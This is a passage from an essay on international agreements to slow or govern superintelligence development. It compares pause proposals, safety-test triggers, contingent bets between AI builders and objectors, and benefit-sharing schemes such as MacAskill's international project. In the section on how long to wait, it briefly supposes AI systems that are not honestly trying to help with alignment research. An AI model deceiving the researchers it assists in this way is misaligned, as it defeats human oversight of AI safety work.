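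The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly measures how much one company would add if its competitors had to do the same. Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop at once, thinks this is a moral failure. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do. Someone who agrees with him could still want the law Amodei proposes, because it would also slow companies that feel no such duty.

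### Choosing a trigger

A good trigger is easy for both sides to observe and occurs before the danger does, but triggers that meet both requirements are hard to find.

MIRI's draft sets its thresholds by the number of operations in a training run. Inspectors can check this number because large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But the draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations, which would need no approval, would match a present-day run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years (3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100). Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

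For this reason, MIRI would restrict research as well as training. If research continued, governments would have to lower the threshold every year until they were monitoring home computers. The draft argues that a research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. It concedes that such bans are normally a bad idea.

The draft's trigger may also come too late. MIRI wanted a halt before AI could do a substantial part of AI research. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without humans. But if existing models already speed up research this much, by the draft's reasoning governments might have to restrict how people use them, which would require more intrusive inspections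 than a limit on training.

Amodei's wait would start when a company has a model with "significantly greater capabilities". This threshold is closer to what people fear than a count of operations, but it is harder to measure. A company could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them qualified. The wait would end after 60 days unless testers found something worrying enough for the agency to extend it. This time limit is easy to verify, but the passing of 60 days is no evidence that a model is safe.

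Expert judgement determines when the longest stages end. MIRI's conditions for ending the halt might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions address what people worry about, but someone has to decide when they are met.

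In a discussion of the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author compared this with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect it. With AI, the alarm would have to come from a panel of experts who often disagree. Governments would find such an alarm harder to rely on, and would more readily suspect a rival of invoking it for some other reason.

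### Who decides what to ban

Plan A relies on open research so that governments can learn what they ought to stop. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay about the plan, has the subtitle "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." The plan runs into difficulty when governments learn the same thing and only one of them finds it scary.

The scenario includes such a case. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its release. The method would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety checks, which examine a model before release, because the model could gain new abilities afterward. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States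 adopts one too.

The critic considers a plan that settles disputes this way incomplete. It has detailed rules for making computing power visible, and for letting each country destroy the other's if the agreement collapses, but none for deciding what to prohibit. The scenario's general principle is that a practice is banned everywhere once a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The critic objects that countries sign agreements, such as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, partly to get away from contests of strength, and sees no particular reason to expect the most powerful countries to make wise decisions about AI. The critic suspects that the plan lacks rules for deciding what to prohibit because any tie-breaking rule that suits Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding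 vote.

Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He argued that even without one, open research and mutual deterrence would be a significant improvement on the present situation. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing, because they would be accepting a definite risk, an economy at the mercy of their main rival, to reduce one that seems vague and uncertain.

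Kokotajlo may be right that Plan A would make the world safer, but each government would still have to judge the deal for itself. Without a procedure for settling disputes, each one becomes a new negotiation, and its result depends on how strong each country has become by then. A country that expects to grow weaker would get little protection from signing.

The two governments could fix part of this by agreeing in advance on what happens while they disagree. If a disputed method stayed off limits until both approved it, the Chinese company would have to wait, and its government would have to persuade the American government or offer it something. This rule would favour the more cautious government in every dispute, so the less cautious one might demand a concession before accepting it. But they would bargain over the rule only once, at the start, before either knew which company would make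 the next discovery.

### Whether a firm "never" can accept a stage

Fewer people oppose superintelligence permanently than talk of a ban suggests. MIRI's draft and the Statement on Superintelligence both include conditions for ending the halts they propose. But some objections, such as the view that humans should keep certain decisions for themselves, would remain even if a system passed every safety test.

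Suppose the objector from the earlier example, who expects disaster with a probability of 50%, values even safe superintelligence at −50. Building now is then worth −525 to this person, testing first −25 and never building 0. Better tests cannot close the gap between −25 and 0, because they address danger and this objection is to superintelligence itself. But if the default is a race, testing first is an improvement of 500, so even someone who says "never" could accept it. If the default is a ban, the same person should refuse testing first unless builders offer something else of value.

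This assumes that the race would produce superintelligence. Someone who thinks the race might fail on its own, because the money runs out or voters turn against it, could fear that a deal makes superintelligence more likely. Plan A gives some grounds for that fear, because it would bring dozens of companies up to the frontier and build many more data centres, all to prepare for a step that the project hopes to take. Alexander would let the final pause run until 2100 if alignment took that long to solve, but he would end it once alignment was solved. A firm opponent would want a different condition on the last step, such as a fresh vote or a veto. Builders who expected to lose the vote would then get less from the deal.

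Early stages are easier to accept than later ones. An opponent of superintelligence can support a register of chips or a year's pause without endorsing anything that follows, as long as these early steps don't make later stages harder to stop.

Häggström's response to Amodei shows that the value of a slowdown depends on what it is compared with. He likens AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 km/h to 50 is not enough and the driver has to stop. After reading the November essay, he concluded that Amodei was offering only 85. Assuming six more generations of models before humans lose control, he estimated that Anthropic's 14-day waits would gain 84 days at most. He says he would normally be grateful for three more months of life, but he considers the gain tiny compared with everything Anthropic could do, including giving up the project. It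 is still a small improvement over continuing at full speed, so whether he should support it depends on whether doing so would make a complete stop less likely.

### How long to wait

Plan A and MIRI's draft both begin by stopping the training of the most capable new models. They differ mainly in how soon that training would resume.

Alexander argues that a deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. His main reason is that agreements break down. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before they expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If governments had not used the time, the race would begin again. His second reason is cheating. The project estimates that a country that hid 1.5% of its own chips might need somewhat more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. Technology would also keep improving until a university's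 computers could train a dangerous model, and stopping that entirely could require authoritarian measures. Meanwhile, the world would go on facing pandemics and nuclear war without the help advanced AI might give.

The project also argues that Plan A would make better use of the time than a complete halt. If a deal collapsed after three years, researchers would have had much more help from improving AI systems under Plan A than under a halt.

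MIRI doubts that early AI systems' help with alignment would be worth the risk. These systems might not be able to solve the hard parts quickly, and systems capable enough to do so might already be too dangerous to build. Researchers would also need either to know that the systems were honestly trying to help or to be able to get useful work from systems that were not. The draft describes both as unlikely.

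Other supporters of a halt argue that it would be easier to administer than Plan A. Under their rule, nobody trains new AI until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea, and violations are fairly easy to recognise. Plan A needs regulators to tell good safety arguments from bad ones, year after year, while companies press for permission to continue. These supporters also point to human cloning as a technology the world has managed to hold back. But cloning never promised anything like the profits or military advantages of AI, so it is weak evidence that a halt on AI would last.

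One of Plan A's co-authors puts the chance that an international deal will dissolve or lose most of its effect within five years at roughly 35–40%, with wide margins of error. If that risk stayed constant, a deal would have a 36–42% chance of still working after ten years and a 5–8% chance after thirty. At that rate, a halt that needs decades would very probably fail, and Plan A, which needs about ten years to reach superintelligence, would more likely than not break down first. The co-author expects better AI to help keep the deal stable but isn't confident of this.

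The project considers a halt of at least three to five years, followed by slow development, much better than racing and only somewhat worse than Plan A. MIRI grants that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, although it might not be enough. Both would therefore gain from a deal that stopped training for five years, if the alternative were no deal. They would find it harder to agree on what to do in the sixth year if the experts were still divided.

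## Agreements that depend on whose forecast proves right

If experts were still divided in the sixth year of a halt, more debate might not lead them to agree. In a tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, spent four months discussing threats to humanity's existence. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Everyone had an incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither group materially changed the other's views.

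A contingent contract makes use of a disagreement about what will happen. Each side expects its own forecast to prove right, so each can think it has the better side of the deal.

### A cake that nobody has seen

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who are about to receive a cake that a robot will divide for them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

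If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob expects the same. Both prefer this bet to sharing, although one of them will get no cake.

The example illustrates a theorem about Pareto-optimal policies, those that nobody can change to one party's benefit without making the other worse off, each by its own beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that when the parties share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights stay fixed. Critch and Russell proved that when beliefs differ, the weights have to move. At any point, each party's weight is proportional to

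starting weight × the probability that the party's beliefs gave to what has happened so far

The robot also has to judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, because she gave red a 90% chance and he gave it 10%. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, so the robot gives her all of it. A robot with fixed, equal weights would cut every cake in half, and no other fixed weights would let both people expect 27.

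The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The forecasting tournament suggests that this is realistic for AI risk. But builders know things about their own models that outsiders don't, so if they seem eager to bet on a test, objectors should ask what the builders have already seen.

Critch had superintelligence in mind from the start. An earlier version of the work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017), describes two nations that could share one extremely powerful AI system or build rival ones. If they find it too hard to agree on how a shared system should behave, they will probably race to build their own. A policy that lets each nation expect to gain from its own forecasts should make sharing more attractive to both.

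### Two blocs and one test

Suppose builders and objectors are dividing 100 units of influence, such as votes on the body that governs AI development or shares of the world's computing power. They agree to run a major safety test on the next generation of models. Builders think there is a 10% chance the test will show the models are dangerous, and objectors think there is a 70% chance.

They could take 50 each whatever happens. Or they could sign a contract under which builders get 80 and objectors 20 if the result is safe, and the reverse if it is dangerous. By their own beliefs, they expect:

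- Builders: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74
- Objectors: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 62

Both prefer the contract to an even split, and neither has had to concede anything about the danger.

The theorem would support an even bolder bet. If builders and objectors start with equal weights, the builders' weight becomes three times the objectors' after a safe result (0.9 against 0.3), and the objectors' weight becomes seven times the builders' after a dangerous one (0.7 against 0.1). If every point of influence is worth the same to them, the side with the larger weight should get all 100 points, so builders would expect 90 and objectors 70. Few governments would risk ending up with nothing, though. If each doubling of influence matters equally to them, the best division is proportional to the weights, so builders get 75 points after a safe result and 12.5 after a dangerous one. The 80/20 contract is a simple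 compromise of the same kind.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Together, the two blocs expect to get 136 from something worth 100, so at least one of them must be wrong. The contract appeals to both only because of that mistake.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that an outside observer should give no weight to agreement of this kind. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some are tired of the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while the rest treasure it and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because people prefer the same option for reasons that contradict each other. An international organisation considering paying for the bridge could not cite their agreement as a reason to build it. The builders and objectors are in the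 same position, because one bloc signs expecting a safe result and the other signs expecting a dangerous one.

Setting such agreements aside also helps with an old problem about collective decisions. Economists have proved that if people's beliefs differ and a planner respects every unanimous preference, one person's beliefs or values dictate the result. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) adds another theorem of this type. Mongin points out that the standard proof relies on at least one case of spurious unanimity, and that a planner who excludes those cases can take everyone into account.

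*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test for telling bets from other deals. As usual, everyone affected must prefer the deal given their own beliefs. There must also be some single belief, which nobody has to actually hold, under which they would all still prefer it.

The 80/20 contract fails this test when the alternative is an even split. Let p be a shared probability that the result is dangerous. Builders then expect 80 − 60p and objectors expect 20 + 60p. Builders get more than 50 only if p is below one half, and objectors only if it is above one half. No value of p satisfies both, because the contract only divides a fixed total of 100 between the two blocs. Gilboa and colleagues prove that every pure bet fails in this way, as long as the parties don't enjoy risk for its own sake.

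Deals between people with different forecasts can still pass the test. In one example, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and an investor gives it 30%. He puts in $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. The deal would be worthwhile for both if they agreed on any chance of success above one in six, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

Testing before building is more like the start-up than the bet. The builder and the objector in the earlier example would still have preferred testing first if they had shared a forecast. If both had put the chance of disaster at 20%, testing first would have been worth 64 to each of them, compared with 0 for never building and −120 for building now. They also valued every outcome identically. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a narrower condition that respects unanimity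 only where people have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes, and their agreement meets it. The test is useful because it can prevent a disaster, which a bet on its result cannot do.

A bet can be wasteful. If Alice and Bob bet on the cake's colour, they get a total of 30 whatever the colour turns out to be, but they would have got 40 by sharing the cake.

### What a bet can still buy

The objection is strongest when the alternative is an even split. But an even split may not be available to builders and objectors, because one or both would rather race.

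Suppose that builders expect 65 from a race and objectors expect 55. No fixed division of 100 can satisfy both, because their expectations add up to 120. Washington and Beijing may face the same deadlock. A contingent contract, in which the split depends on whose forecast proves right, can sometimes break it. Suppose the side that is right gets 70 and the other gets 30. If builders are 90% confident in their forecast and objectors are 70% confident in theirs, builders expect 66 and objectors expect 58. Both would sign, because each expects more from the contract than from a race.

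If a race would really leave each of them with 25, even the loser does better under the contract. In that case the contract also passes the no-betting test, because both blocs would prefer it if they shared an accurate view of the race. Agreeing to race would be a case of spurious unanimity. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates the term with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Mongin held that spurious agreement gives an observer no reason to approve of an option, but he did not think it showed that the option was bad. An observer who has other reasons to want the race stopped can therefore support the contract, even though the parties sign it for incompatible reasons.

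Such a bet works only if it is about the disagreement that keeps the blocs from reaching a deal. A bet on a safety test will not persuade an American government not to race if it expects to win because it has more chips. That government would need a bet about chips, such as one on the size of its lead in 2029, and China would have to expect a smaller lead than America does.

A second defence of the contract is that it moves influence towards whoever forecasts better. That would be valuable in a field where decisions depend heavily on forecasts, but one test is weak evidence of skill. The objectors themselves give a safe result a 30% chance, so they could easily lose the bet and still be right about the danger.

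Several smaller bets would measure accuracy better. Suppose the blocs start with 50 points of influence each and run five independent tests, with the same forecasts for each test, and each result moves 6 points to the bloc it favours. Builders still expect to end with 74 points on average and objectors still expect 62, and five results favouring the same bloc would still produce an 80/20 division. But objectors' forecasts imply only about a 1 in 400 chance of five safe results, while builders' forecasts imply a 59% chance. After five safe results, it would be reasonable to trust the builders' forecasts more.

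The parties could also tie policy to the evidence without shifting influence between them, as the triggers in a staged deal do. In *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, the economist Ross McKitrick (2007) similarly proposed a carbon tax that depends on how much the world warms. People who expect little warming should expect a low tax, and people who expect a lot should expect a high one, so both groups should expect the tax they want. In *Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule*, McKitrick and Lee (2017) found in a formal model that wider disagreement about warming reduces support for a fixed tax, while a tax that follows the evidence wins a majority however much people disagree. The evidence-based tax also held up fairly well when some people voted dishonestly.

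That result comes from a model, not a real vote, and people would still have to agree on where the tax starts and how steeply it rises. The same argument would arise over AI. Builders would want light restrictions that tighten slowly after bad results, and objectors would want the first bad result to stop development. A carbon tax can respond after some of the warming has happened, but the first clear evidence that AI is dangerous could be the disaster the restrictions were meant to prevent.

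### Bets on extinction

If AI kills everyone, the people who predicted it cannot collect their winnings. A bet on extinction therefore has to pay the pessimist first.

The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI (Caplan, 2017). Caplan, who thinks the fear of AI is fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking around on the Earth's surface on that date. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, sums up the method as "The optimist prepays the pessimist." He has now made a second bet on the same terms, paying $250 for a possible $500 on the same date.

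The economist Scott Sumner commented in 2017 that, apart from its value as public debate, the bet was just a loan. Caplan more or less agreed. He saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, since at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky didn't offer it as a serious forecast either. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one, and Yudkowsky joked that he was using Caplan's winning record to keep the world from ending. We therefore can't infer much from the terms about how likely either man thought extinction was.

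A larger bet had similar problems. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe him €20,000, adjusted for inflation. Commenters told Colbourn that he could have borrowed the money more cheaply. He replied that banks would not lend to him without a stable income and that he mainly wanted to show how seriously he took the danger. Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he got back at least 60% of what he was owed. Others wanted collateral for a similar bet, but one participant had heard, second-hand from a lawyer, that a court would not enforce such a bet even if a house secured the debt.

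Builders could give objectors extra control over the pace of development now, and objectors would return more than they received if humanity is still alive on an agreed date. Control would be more useful to objectors than money to spend before extinction, because they could use it to make extinction less likely. But this makes the bet unfair. If humanity survived because objectors used their control well, they would still have to return the extra, as if their forecast had been wrong.

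### Signals that arrive in time

The blocs would do better to bet on something that will be known while everyone is still alive, such as the results of safety tests, the speed of AI research or the growth of the world economy. This works only if their forecasts differ for the period before the danger arrives. If builders and objectors expect the same test results over the next three years and disagree only about what happens after that, they have nothing to bet on yet.

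Research speed is the earliest of these signals. METR (2025) notes that AI developers already monitor whether their systems can automate AI research, because automation might compress years of progress into months. It also found that experts disagree significantly about what the measurements imply, with some expecting an economic transformation and others doubting it. A contract should therefore depend on the measurement rather than on an interpretation of it. METR's more recent finding, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, would have settled a bet on whether any company would reach that speed by the end of 2026. The blocs would still have needed to specify beforehand what companies should do in response.

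Economic growth is easier to observe but may come too late. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet with Karnofsky, who expects AI to transform the world economy but can't say whether for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if any of several dramatic changes happens by the end of 2044, including a fourfold rise in inflation-adjusted world output. By the time output had risen that much, superintelligence might already exist.

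Safety tests most directly measure what people fear, but they are also the easiest to manipulate. Under the 80/20 contract, a safe result is worth 60 points more to builders than a dangerous one, so they would have reason to choose an easy test or train their models to pass it. Objectors would have just as much reason to choose a test that almost any model would fail. The blocs would need to agree on the test and the pass mark before anyone knew how the models would do, and find testers with no stake in the result.

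Even then, the loser might dispute the result. Caplan and Yudkowsky reduced this risk by using a fact anyone can check and agreeing to take unclear cases to a third party acceptable to both. Caplan and Karnofsky rely more on trust, because Caplan decides whether Karnofsky has won and would have to pay him if so. That may be good enough for $5,000 between two people with public reputations, but a government about to lose most of its influence over superintelligence would be much more tempted to find fault with the test.

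The loser might also accept the result but leave the agreement. Critch and Russell warn that these contracts help only if the parties are still willing to honour them once the bets are settled. Builders who expected 74 when they signed would have 20 after a dangerous result, and might then expect to get more than that by racing. The five smaller tests would make leaving less tempting at first, since a bloc loses at most 6 points on each test and can still come out ahead after losing the first two. After four losses, it would be down to 26 and could not get back to 50.

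## Sharing AI's benefits and control in return for consent

A bloc that has lost most of its bets will keep to an agreement only if it still gets something it would lose by leaving, which could be a share of AI's gains. The same kind of offer might persuade a state to stop pursuing superintelligence, or to stop objecting to others pursuing it.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies three motives behind such proposals. Some people want AI to speed up growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI on their own terms. Leading states may also share benefits for strategic reasons, such as winning support for export controls or getting other governments to adopt safety rules.

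### Aid and exchange

Someone who wants poorer countries to prosper has reason to give them aid whatever they do about superintelligence. In an exchange, by contrast, a country that refuses the terms loses the benefit. For example, the United States could let an ally use models that American companies don't sell to the public, on condition that the ally stops anyone on its territory from building dangerous models. Earlier treaties offered similar exchanges. The Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons.

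Offering a country AI's benefits can win its consent only if it can't get the same benefits without consenting. Dennis and colleagues warn that deliberate sharing may be redundant, because AI already spreads through ordinary trade. By January 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Many could not afford to use them much, since a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. But the cost of running models was falling fast. A government that expects cheap access soon has little reason to make large concessions for it now.

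A leading state can make its offer more valuable by restricting trade first. Dennis and colleagues point out that it could put new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread, then relax them for countries that sign an agreement. Like a threat, this leaves other countries worse off if they don't sign, and those that do sign may still end up worse off than before the controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a non-proliferation treaty for AI whose members could withhold the most advanced chips from "compute havens".

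Paying for restraint can also backfire. A government with no serious AI programme has nothing to give up, so it might start one in the hope of being paid to stop.

### What a state could receive

| Offer | What the recipient gains | What the giver risks | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Money for any purpose | The expense, and a recipient that spends it on its own AI | Future payments, but not past ones |
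| AI services | Advanced models without the cost of building them | Misuse, or theft of the models | Easily if the giver runs them, hardly at all if the recipient has a copy |
| Computing power | The means to build and run its own systems | A new competitor, or chips that end up with a rival | Easily if rented, with difficulty once chips have arrived |
| Ownership shares | Income that grows with the industry | Lost profits and foreign influence | Only by seizing or diluting the shares |
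| Security assurances | Protection, or a promise of no attack | A costly obligation, or the loss of a military option | Easily, since the recipient holds only a promise |
| Votes and vetoes | A say in what developers build | Slow or blocked decisions | By breaking the agreement, unless the recipient has a physical means of stopping development |

Some of these offers are worth little on their own. Chips need electricity and skilled staff, and AI services need internet access, which about a third of the world's people do not reliably have. Training staff is only a partial solution, since by one 2022 count only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

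Cash is the most flexible offer, but recipients have reason to doubt that it will arrive. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations' target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid. Ownership depends less on donors choosing to give each year. Dennis and colleagues describe an international body that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay out the dividends. Its income would tend to rise as AI grew more powerful, which is also when displaced workers would most need the money.

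Security assurances can include protection as well as promises. A leading state could make both itself and others safer by sharing AI that defends against cyberattacks or detects new epidemics. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in space.

How much a state will demand depends on what it is giving up. A country that only uses AI might agree to safety rules in return for cheaper services, while one with a serious chance of building superintelligence would probably also want power, such as a veto or advanced military technology. Benefits and power overlap, since a large enough payment that nobody can reverse is also a form of power.

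### Capability spreads danger, and money leaves dependence

In an invented example, a trailing state has a 20% chance of winning a race for a prize worth 100, and gets nothing if it loses. Racing is therefore worth 20 to it. The leader offers it benefits worth 25 to stop. If the benefits come in instalments that end when the state starts racing again, it does better by stopping.

Now suppose the leader compensates the state with chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. In ordinary use they are worth the same 25, but they also raise the state's chance of winning to 40%, and the leader can't take them back. The state could keep the 25 and use its better odds to race for another 40.

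Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition that support the same conclusion. In these models, sharing technology can narrow the gap enough to draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing can also help people misuse AI, for example to develop biological weapons, and developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Sharing technology is therefore a poor way to compensate states for joining an agreement meant to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

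Money avoids most of these problems, although a recipient can spend it on chips unless someone controls their sale. The instalments in the example kept the state from racing only because the leader could stop them. The leader could also stop them in a quarrel over trade or territory, and by then the recipient might have lost the companies and researchers it would need to rejoin the race. Recipients would therefore want payments that are hard to withdraw, but leaders would want to keep the power to stop them. It is also unclear whether any promise would last once one side had superintelligence.

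Between these extremes, a leader could offer AI services from its own computers. It could watch for misuse, limit what the models will do, and provide models a generation behind the best or systems built only for medicine or farming. This reduces the danger but can make recipients more dependent on the leader. A country whose hospitals and tax offices run on a foreign model could suffer more from losing access than from a missed payment.

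A veto gives a state power over AI development without giving it the knowledge to build AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system of operating licences that, in its simplest version, lets each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing power. The same paper considers a rule that access to leading models must be shared, perhaps at a market price, which would let a state that stopped training models keep using good ones.

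Such a key would be much harder for the leader to take back than a yearly payment. But its holder could use it in an unrelated dispute, which would put hospitals and tax offices in the leading country at risk too. A critic of Plan A similarly objected to leaving an economy at the mercy of its main rival. Dennis and colleagues also judge that controls built into chips need substantial research to establish whether they are feasible.

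### MacAskill's international project

The philosopher William MacAskill combines most of these offers in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He proposes a project to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. He expects many of the proposal's details to be wrong.

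The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and MacAskill chose the other four for their place in the semiconductor supply chain. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy in.

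| Party | Ownership | What it gives up | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Sole control of AGI, and large training runs outside the project | Profits, a majority on ordinary decisions, and half the project's computing power on its soil |
| Eight other founders | 15% together | Large training runs outside the project | Profits, votes, advanced chips and access to kill switches |
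| Later members | Up to 23% together | Large training runs outside the project | Profits and, for countries, votes and advanced chips |
| Non-members in good standing | 10% together | Large training runs without permission, and attacks on members | Profits, AI services and products, and promises to respect their sovereignty |
| All other states | None | Nothing | No AI-related trade |

A run is "large" here if it uses more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Members could carry out large runs with the project's approval, under oversight to ensure that their models could not automate much of AI research.

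Votes would follow ownership, except that companies would have none. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other parties would hold only 48% between them, so they could not pass a major decision if the United States opposed it. But the United States would need at least five of the other founders, so any four of them could block a major decision. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision by themselves.

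MacAskill proposes safeguards beyond voting, because the United States might create AGI and then seize the data centres. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

Countries outside the project would get much less. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and every country except the founders stayed in good standing without joining, their 10% share would be $100 billion, or about $13 a year for each of their roughly 7.5 billion people. Half would be divided equally between countries and half by population, so people in small countries would get more than the average. Access to AI services and the promises about sovereignty might well be worth more to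 these countries than the dividend. MacAskill concedes that his choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international limit on American control.

The United States would have to prefer this to building AGI alone. MacAskill suggests that it would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to sell them to China. He admits that such threats are far from likely today, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close.

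China would have less reason to accept. It could buy at most the 23% on offer to later members, which is not enough to block a major decision. If it stayed outside in good standing, it would have to give up large training runs in return for a small dividend and some promises. A government that refuses to be permanently second would probably reject both. MacAskill himself acknowledges that this project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that leaving China out risks a race or conflict.

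The design also offers little to people who oppose superintelligence itself. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which MacAskill expects to bring AGI sooner. In exchange, the project would have a large enough lead to slow down or pause at dangerous moments. People who object because of the risk might accept that trade if they trusted the project to pause, but those who think humans should never build superintelligence would be funding its development.

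### What became of the Windfall Clause

An earlier proposal, the Windfall Clause, published by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, did not involve governments. AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's output. They would make the promise before they had enormous profits to lose. The recipients would not have to do anything in return, so the proposal was closer to aid than to exchange.

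OpenAI's for-profit arm similarly capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025 the company was planning to drop the cap to attract investment, and it did so that October. When Dennis and colleagues wrote their report, no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure requiring it to distribute profits above a threshold. They note that companies owe duties to shareholders, and that once the windfall arrived, keeping such a promise could cost a company more than the benefit to its reputation was worth.

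In 2026, proposals shifted from sharing AI companies' future profits to sharing their equity, as the Chinese news site ifeng described in October. A bill that Senator Sanders introduced in June would make large AI companies put 50% of their equity into a national fund, which would pay 5% of its value to Americans each year. In mid-October, Anthropic announced it would put 5% of its shares into a public-benefit fund if shareholders approve. The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than an independent charity. Hours later, Elon Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX, the parent of his AI company.

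*The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a voluntary pledge with more than 1,000 signatories, also calls on people who profit from AI to help fund a permanent basic income. Shares have an advantage over the original clause because their owners benefit even if no company ever reaches a windfall. But Sanders's fund and Musk's gift would go to Americans, so they would offer nothing to a foreign government deciding whether to give up its own AI programme. None of these plans makes the money conditional on anyone's restraint.

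### The offers of 2026

China and the United States both made large offers to other countries in 2026. In July, Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The official account of the speech, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), mentions no requirement that recipients limit their own AI development. The organisation had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to approve its founding agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

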